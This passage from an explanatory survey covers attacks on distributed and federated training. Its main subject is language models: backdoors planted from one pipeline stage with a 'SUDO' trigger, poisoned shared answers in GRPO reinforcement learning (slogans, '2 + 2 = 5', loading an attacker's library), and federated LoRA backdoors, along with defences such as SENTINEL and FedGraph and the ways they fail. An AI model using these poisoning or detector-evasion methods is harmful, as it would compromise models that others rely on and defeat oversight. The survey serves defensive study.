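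Zhang and colleagues' 2023 defence has every car share a map that marks each area as free, occupied or unknown. If one car marks a place as occupied and another marks it as free, at least one is wrong. Each car also checks its final list of objects against the merged map, and raises an alarm if a listed object is in a free area or a moving obstacle on the map matches no listed object. The defence detected 91.5% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

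The check works only where an honest car can see the area. Shared data are most useful in places the receiving car can't see, and if only the attacker can see such a place, no other car can contradict its data. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) argue in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* that false objects in blind spots seldom matter, because these areas tend to be far away. In one example, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim. A pedestrian hidden behind a nearby parked van would be an exception.

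Their own attack shifts a real, clearly visible car by up to half a metre in each scan, instead of inventing one. If a car 4 metres long appears half a metre to the side, the false position covers about 2 square metres of free road. The 2023 check misses this because it raises an alarm only at about 2.7 square metres. Defences that compare whole feature maps do no better, because the attack changes only about 50 of some 140,000 locations.

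Sending features for the shifted position rarely works on its own, because the honest cars' features show the true position and outweigh the attacker's. The attacker therefore multiplies its features by a factor, much as in model replacement. The 2026 paper measures success by the overlap between the detected car and the intended false position, where 1 is a perfect match. In one example, the overlap rose from 0.31 without scaling to 0.71 with a factor of 1.5, but fell to about 0.6 with factors of 2.5 or more.

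Shifting another car's apparent position by half a metre once is harmless, but the victim's software tracks other cars over time and predicts where they are going. Repeated shifts towards the victim's lane therefore look like a car cutting in. In simulated driving, this caused needless braking in 75% of scenarios. When a car really was approaching, shifting its apparent position out of the way raised the risk of collision in 40% of scenarios.

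Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of these attacks. The 2026 paper's defence, PoseGuard, checks for anomalies only around objects that affect the car's next decision, so thousands of normal features don't hide a small change. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected 58% to 84% of the attacks.

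## Language models trained across untrusted machines

In most of the systems described so far, each participant's computer can hold the whole model. A language model with billions of parameters often doesn't fit on one home computer, and training it takes far more computation than one volunteer can supply. Several projects now pool computers over the internet, and some let anyone join. How an attacker can interfere depends on how a project divides the work.

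### Copies or layers

In data parallelism, every machine holds a full copy of the model and trains it on part of the data. The machines then average their updates, as in federated averaging, so robust rules such as Krum can replace the average. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds only a few consecutive layers, called a stage. It runs the previous stage's output through its own layers and sends the results, called activations, to the next stage. The last stage computes the loss. Gradients then travel back through the stages, and each machine uses them to update its own layers.

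Suppose a text enters a three-stage pipeline as the number 1. The first machine doubles it, the second adds 3 and the third squares the result, which gives 2, 5 and 25. If the second machine sends 6 instead of 5, the third correctly computes 36. It can't detect the error, because 6 would be the right number for a different text.

Comparing the three machines' updates wouldn't help, because each machine updates different parameters. Large projects usually combine both methods and have several machines hold each stage. Krum or the median can then compare weight updates within a stage, but they can't check the activations, because the machines process different texts. If three machines hold the second stage and receive 2, 10 and 40 from three texts, they should send 5, 13 and 43. The median, 13, is right for only one of the texts.

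### One stage out of four

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that plants a backdoor from a single middle stage of a training pipeline. An earlier attack on pipelines flipped the signs of activations and sent back noise, which anyone monitoring the model's performance would notice.

The researchers divided Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, into four stages of four layers each and gave the attacker control of the second. The pipeline then trained the model further on conversations about finance. The attacker couldn't read the text or choose the training examples, which ruled out data poisoning. The attacker wanted the finished model to answer dangerous requests whenever they contained the word "SUDO".

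The original model was public, so the attacker could prepare in advance. It trained a backdoor into a private copy, changing only the four layers in its own stage. During the shared training, it added the difference between the altered and original layers to its stage in small portions. One stage was enough because every request passes through it, and because the attacker had trained its layers to work with the other 12. Those 12 layers kept changing during the finance training, but evidently not enough to break the backdoor.

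Ersoy and colleagues measured success with an "alignment" rate. They gave the model dangerous requests it had not seen in training, then calculated the share of its replies that Llama Guard 3, a separate model that classifies text, labelled safe. The rate doesn't cover honesty or other things that "alignment" can mean.

With the trigger, the rate of safe replies fell from 80% to 6%. A model trained on the finance data without an attack also gave unsafe replies about 20% of the time, compared with 94% under the attack. The loss on finance conversations hardly changed.

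They then trained the finished model to give safe replies to dangerous requests. The backdoor still worked on just over 60% of the test requests. When the attacker had instead added the whole change at the start, the same safety training erased the backdoor.

The experiment tested one small model on one dataset, with no defence. The attacker knew which layers it would hold, though with extra work it could prepare a change for every possible stage. No other machine held the same stage, so the attacker's weights were never averaged with those of honest machines.

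### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

Participants can also train language models together by exchanging plain text instead of gradients or activations. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to questions, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each participant can generate some of the answers and send them to the others. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen showed in *Hail to the Thief* (2025) that a dishonest participant can use these answers to teach the other models unwanted behaviour.

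They studied a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several answers to the same question. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Every word of an answer gets the same advantage. Suppose three of a group's 12 answers come from an attacker, and all three are correct but begin with an irrelevant slogan. Three of the nine honest answers are also correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The slogan appears only in correct answers, so the honest models learn to write it.

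In the main tests, one of four participants was malicious. The models had about 1.5 billion parameters and trained on school mathematics or programming problems. Blagoev and colleagues tried four attacks:

- The slogan "All hail to the thief" appeared in nearly 100% of honest models' answers within 40 rounds.
- The false sum 2 + 2 = 5 reached about 90%. The attacker used it only in questions where the sum came up naturally.
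- An instruction to load the attacker's software library reached just over 50% in programming answers. The attacker could put harmful code in the library later.
- Needlessly long answers more than doubled the length of honest models' answers, which would make the finished model more expensive to run.

The attacker has more power if participants choose their own questions, because it then writes every answer in a group. If all the answers are correct, $\sigma$ is zero and the models learn nothing from the group, so the attacker deliberately gets some wrong. If a share $q$ of the answers is correct and poisoned, each of those has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. Multiplying by $q$ gives the total push towards the poisoned text, $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is largest when $q$ is one half. Blagoev and colleagues also conclude that one half is the best share. When participants chose their own questions,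 the false-sum attack lost little strength as the share of malicious participants fell, but when all participants answered the same questions, a very small malicious share was not enough for the attack to work.

They tested two defences. The first works only if all participants have identical models. Each participant checks that every word fragment in an incoming answer is among the 50 most likely at that point according to its own model. This stopped the slogan and the software library but not the false sum, probably because "5" is a plausible enough continuation of "2 + 2 =". It also didn't stop the long answers, which the attacker had generated with the shared model itself.

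In the second defence, another language model judges each answer and sets its reward to zero if it looks malicious. This also stopped the slogan and the library. The false sum spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it, and the defence did not stop the long answers. The table shows how often different judges accepted three kinds of answers, with each judge's size given as its number of parameters.

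| Judge | False sum | Slogan | Honest, good answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 billion, reasons first | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion, verdict only | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion, reasons first | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion, reasons first | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The judge used in the defence (first row) rejected a quarter of the good answers. The largest judge accepted nearly all of them but often ignored the slogan as irrelevant to the mathematics.

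Limiting answer length would contain the fourth attack, though some problems need long answers. If all participants had identical models, exactly reproducible computation and public random seeds, they could regenerate each answer and reject any that differed. Blagoev and colleagues did not build such a system or test attackers who know the defence and try to manipulate the judge.

### How SENTINEL checks the messages between stages

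Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted machines called verifiers between the stages of a pipeline. All activations and gradients pass through them. The check has five steps:

1. For the first 1,000 training steps, only honest machines take part. The verifier keeps a running average of the activations each stage sends forward, and another of the gradients it sends back.
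2. Once outsiders have joined, the verifier measures how far each message is from the running average. It uses four measures, such as the mean difference and the share of numbers with the opposite sign.
3. It flags a message if any of these distances is unusual compared with recent honest ones.
4. Five flags lead to a ban, and an extreme deviation leads to one immediately. A long enough run of clean steps cancels a flag.
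5. The verifier warns those at later stages, so that they don't blame honest machines for passing on corrupted numbers. The affected machines receive the average gradient instead of the real one, which lets training continue.

For step 3, let $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ be the values below which a quarter, half and three quarters of the recent distances lie. The verifier flags a distance $\Gamma$ if

$$|\Gamma - q_2| \ge k\,(q_3 - q_1)$$

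If the three values are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and $k$ is the conventional 1.5, the method flags any distance of 1.6 or more. It adjusts $k$ during training to keep false alarms rare, for instance below 1%.

This check shows whether a message resembles what the stage normally sends, but not whether the numbers are right for this text. In the three-stage example, if a stage usually sends anything from 5 to 43, the check wouldn't detect a machine that sends 6 instead of 5.

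SENTINEL needs more trust than a fully open system offers. The verifiers must be honest, and so must the machines at the first and last stages, which handle the text and compute the loss. At every other stage, fewer than half of the machines may be malicious. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment achieves this with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if the number of malicious machines $b$ satisfies

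$$b \le \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}}$$

where $p$ is the number of stages and $d$ is the number of machines at each. The main test had 16 stages with eight machines each. For a probability of 95%, the right-hand side is then negative, so the guarantee doesn't cover even one attacker. With 100 machines at each stage, it covers 528 out of 1,600. The main test avoided this problem by making exactly two of the eight machines at each stage malicious.

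The model in that test had 0.6 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results. Lower loss is better, and the loss without an attack was 3.82.

| Attack | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL | Attackers caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations replaced by zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Subtle noise in activations | 7.68 | 3.83 | 100% |
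| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Subtle noise in gradients | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79% |
| All gradient signs reversed | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
| 1% of gradient signs reversed | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

The subtle noise, which follows the idea of *A Little Is Enough*, ruined training when added to the activations but did much less harm when added to the gradients.

Across more than 75 attack setups, SENTINEL mostly caught the attacks that did the most damage and missed weaker ones. This fits the paper's theorem, which bounds the harm from errors that stay below a fixed detection threshold. But the missed attacks still did harm, since a rise in loss from 3.82 to 3.99 means the model gives the correct next word fragment about 16% less probability on average. SENTINEL never detected four gradient attacks in the main test, which doesn't fit the introduction's description of detection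 scores as consistently above 90%.

Comparing each message with the current average across machines, instead of a running average, worked badly. Under an attack with delayed activations, 77% of the machines this version flagged were honest, and the loss rose to 6.25.

Results were also weaker for larger models. On a model with 4 billion parameters trained across 176 machines, SENTINEL caught 69% of attackers, although the loss was only 0.05 higher than without an attack. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, it completely missed one kind of noise in the activations. In most tests, only some of the attackers were active at once. False alarms increased when more than 60% of the attackers were active at once, which a single owner of many machines could easily arrange.

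Another option is to give every piece of work to two machines and compare the results. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' comparison, this caught every attacker but halved the training speed, from about 13,000 to 6,500 tokens per second.

SENTINEL isn't designed to detect backdoors. In Ersoy and colleagues' attack, the attacker's stage runs with slightly altered weights and the trigger needn't appear during the shared training, so the stage's activations would probably look normal. Having a second machine repeat the stage's work should reveal the altered weights if that machine is honest and has its own copy of the stage, but nobody appears to have tested either method against this attack.

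### Federated fine-tuning

Organisations with private text can also adapt an existing language model together. They often use LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In its main example, *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains about 17 million parameters for a model with 6.7 billion. Each client still sends a complete update, so the server can compare clients.

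Chen and colleagues tested five backdoor attacks on three models with about 7 billion parameters. Up to four of the ten clients were malicious. The table shows one attack on Llama 2. Each cell gives how often the model behaved as the attacker wanted, first without the trigger and then with it.

| Attacker's goal | Averaging | FLAME | FedGraph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer dangerous requests | 44%, 44% | 40%, 48% | 1%, 10% |
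| Express negative opinions | 3%, 92% | 2%, 84% | 0%, 0% |
| Refuse ordinary requests | 1%, 91% | 1%, 89% | 0%, 0% |
| Misclassify film reviews | 46%, 74% | 43%, 73% | 40%, 37% |

FLAME, which keeps the main cluster of updates, gave little protection. In the first row, the trigger made no difference under averaging, so the attack weakened the model's safety in general instead of planting a hidden backdoor. Ordinary safety tests could reveal this general weakening, whereas the pipeline backdoor reduced safety mainly when the trigger was present.

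FedGraph relies on the observation that malicious clients share a goal, so their updates resemble each other more than honest clients' updates do. The server links two clients if their updates point in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.8). It describes each client by its position in this network, such as how many links it has, and discards clients whose positions are unusual. On average, FedGraph detected 95.5% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 2.33% of honest ones.

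The abstract reports that FedGraph consistently reduced attack success to below 10%, but the full results include higher figures, such as 21% for dangerous requests on Llama 2. The misclassification rates are even higher, but the trigger hardly changes them, so they mostly reflect ordinary errors.

Like FoolsGold, FedGraph can miss a lone attacker, and a group could presumably vary its updates to avoid detection. *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang et al., 2026) reports that a single participant in shared training planted a backdoor with an 80% success rate, while a detector caught only 7% of the malicious activity.

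### Public training runs

Some public projects, including INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) and Psyche Consilience (40 billion), admit only approved participants. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 1.2-billion-parameter model in a run that anyone could join. Participants held full copies of the model, sent updates and earned cryptocurrency according to a score.

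The scoring system, Gauntlet, tests an update $\Delta$ by applying a small part of it to the model $\theta$ and measuring how much the loss $L$ falls:

$$\text{score} = L(\theta) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta)$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the trial step. Gauntlet also assigns each participant its own training data. An honest update should reduce the loss more on that data than on other data, while an update copied from someone else should not. To discourage people from registering many weak machines, payments rise with the square of the score. This matters to someone who wants money but not to someone who wants to plant a backdoor.

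In each round, the validators ran the loss test on only five participants, while the model used updates from 15. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system can miss malicious behaviour, and that one bad update may do harm before the sender's score falls. They scale all updates to the same length to limit the damage. A backdoor would be hard to catch with the loss test, because an update can improve the model on ordinary text and still plant one.

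In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter model. Anyone could join, but participants were expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which are expensive data-centre hardware. On average, 24.4 participants sent updates in each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them. It rejected poor updates and suspected copies, but it also capped the number at 20 and deliberately kept some participants in reserve, so the difference doesn't show how many attacks there were.

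Runs that split a model by layer have different checks. Pluralis Research, the company where the SENTINEL paper was written, used more than 1,700 consumer-grade processors in its first public run. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a later run that trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days on 330 volunteer machines. Anyone with a fast enough connection could join, but only at the middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself.

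An admission server checked each volunteer's software package to prevent malicious behaviour. Such a check doesn't verify the machine's later computations. In its undated overview of Agora, Pluralis says that protection against participants who want to disrupt training is future work and "not yet implemented".

Machines holding the same stage in Agora regularly average their weights. Averaging would dilute a change made by one machine, though an attacker could try to compensate by making the change larger, as in model replacement. The attacker in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment held a middle stage.

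In that run, coordinating machines called trainers passed the activations between stages, and SENTINEL was designed to run on such machines. According to Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*, participants in a September 2026 run with 13 billion parameters instead routed activations directly to each other. SENTINEL would therefore need somewhere else to run its trusted verifiers.

No successful attack on any of these public runs appears to be known. That is weak evidence of safety, because a backdoor needn't affect the loss that operators monitor. Attackers may also have had little reason to try. Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, so few people are likely to depend on it.
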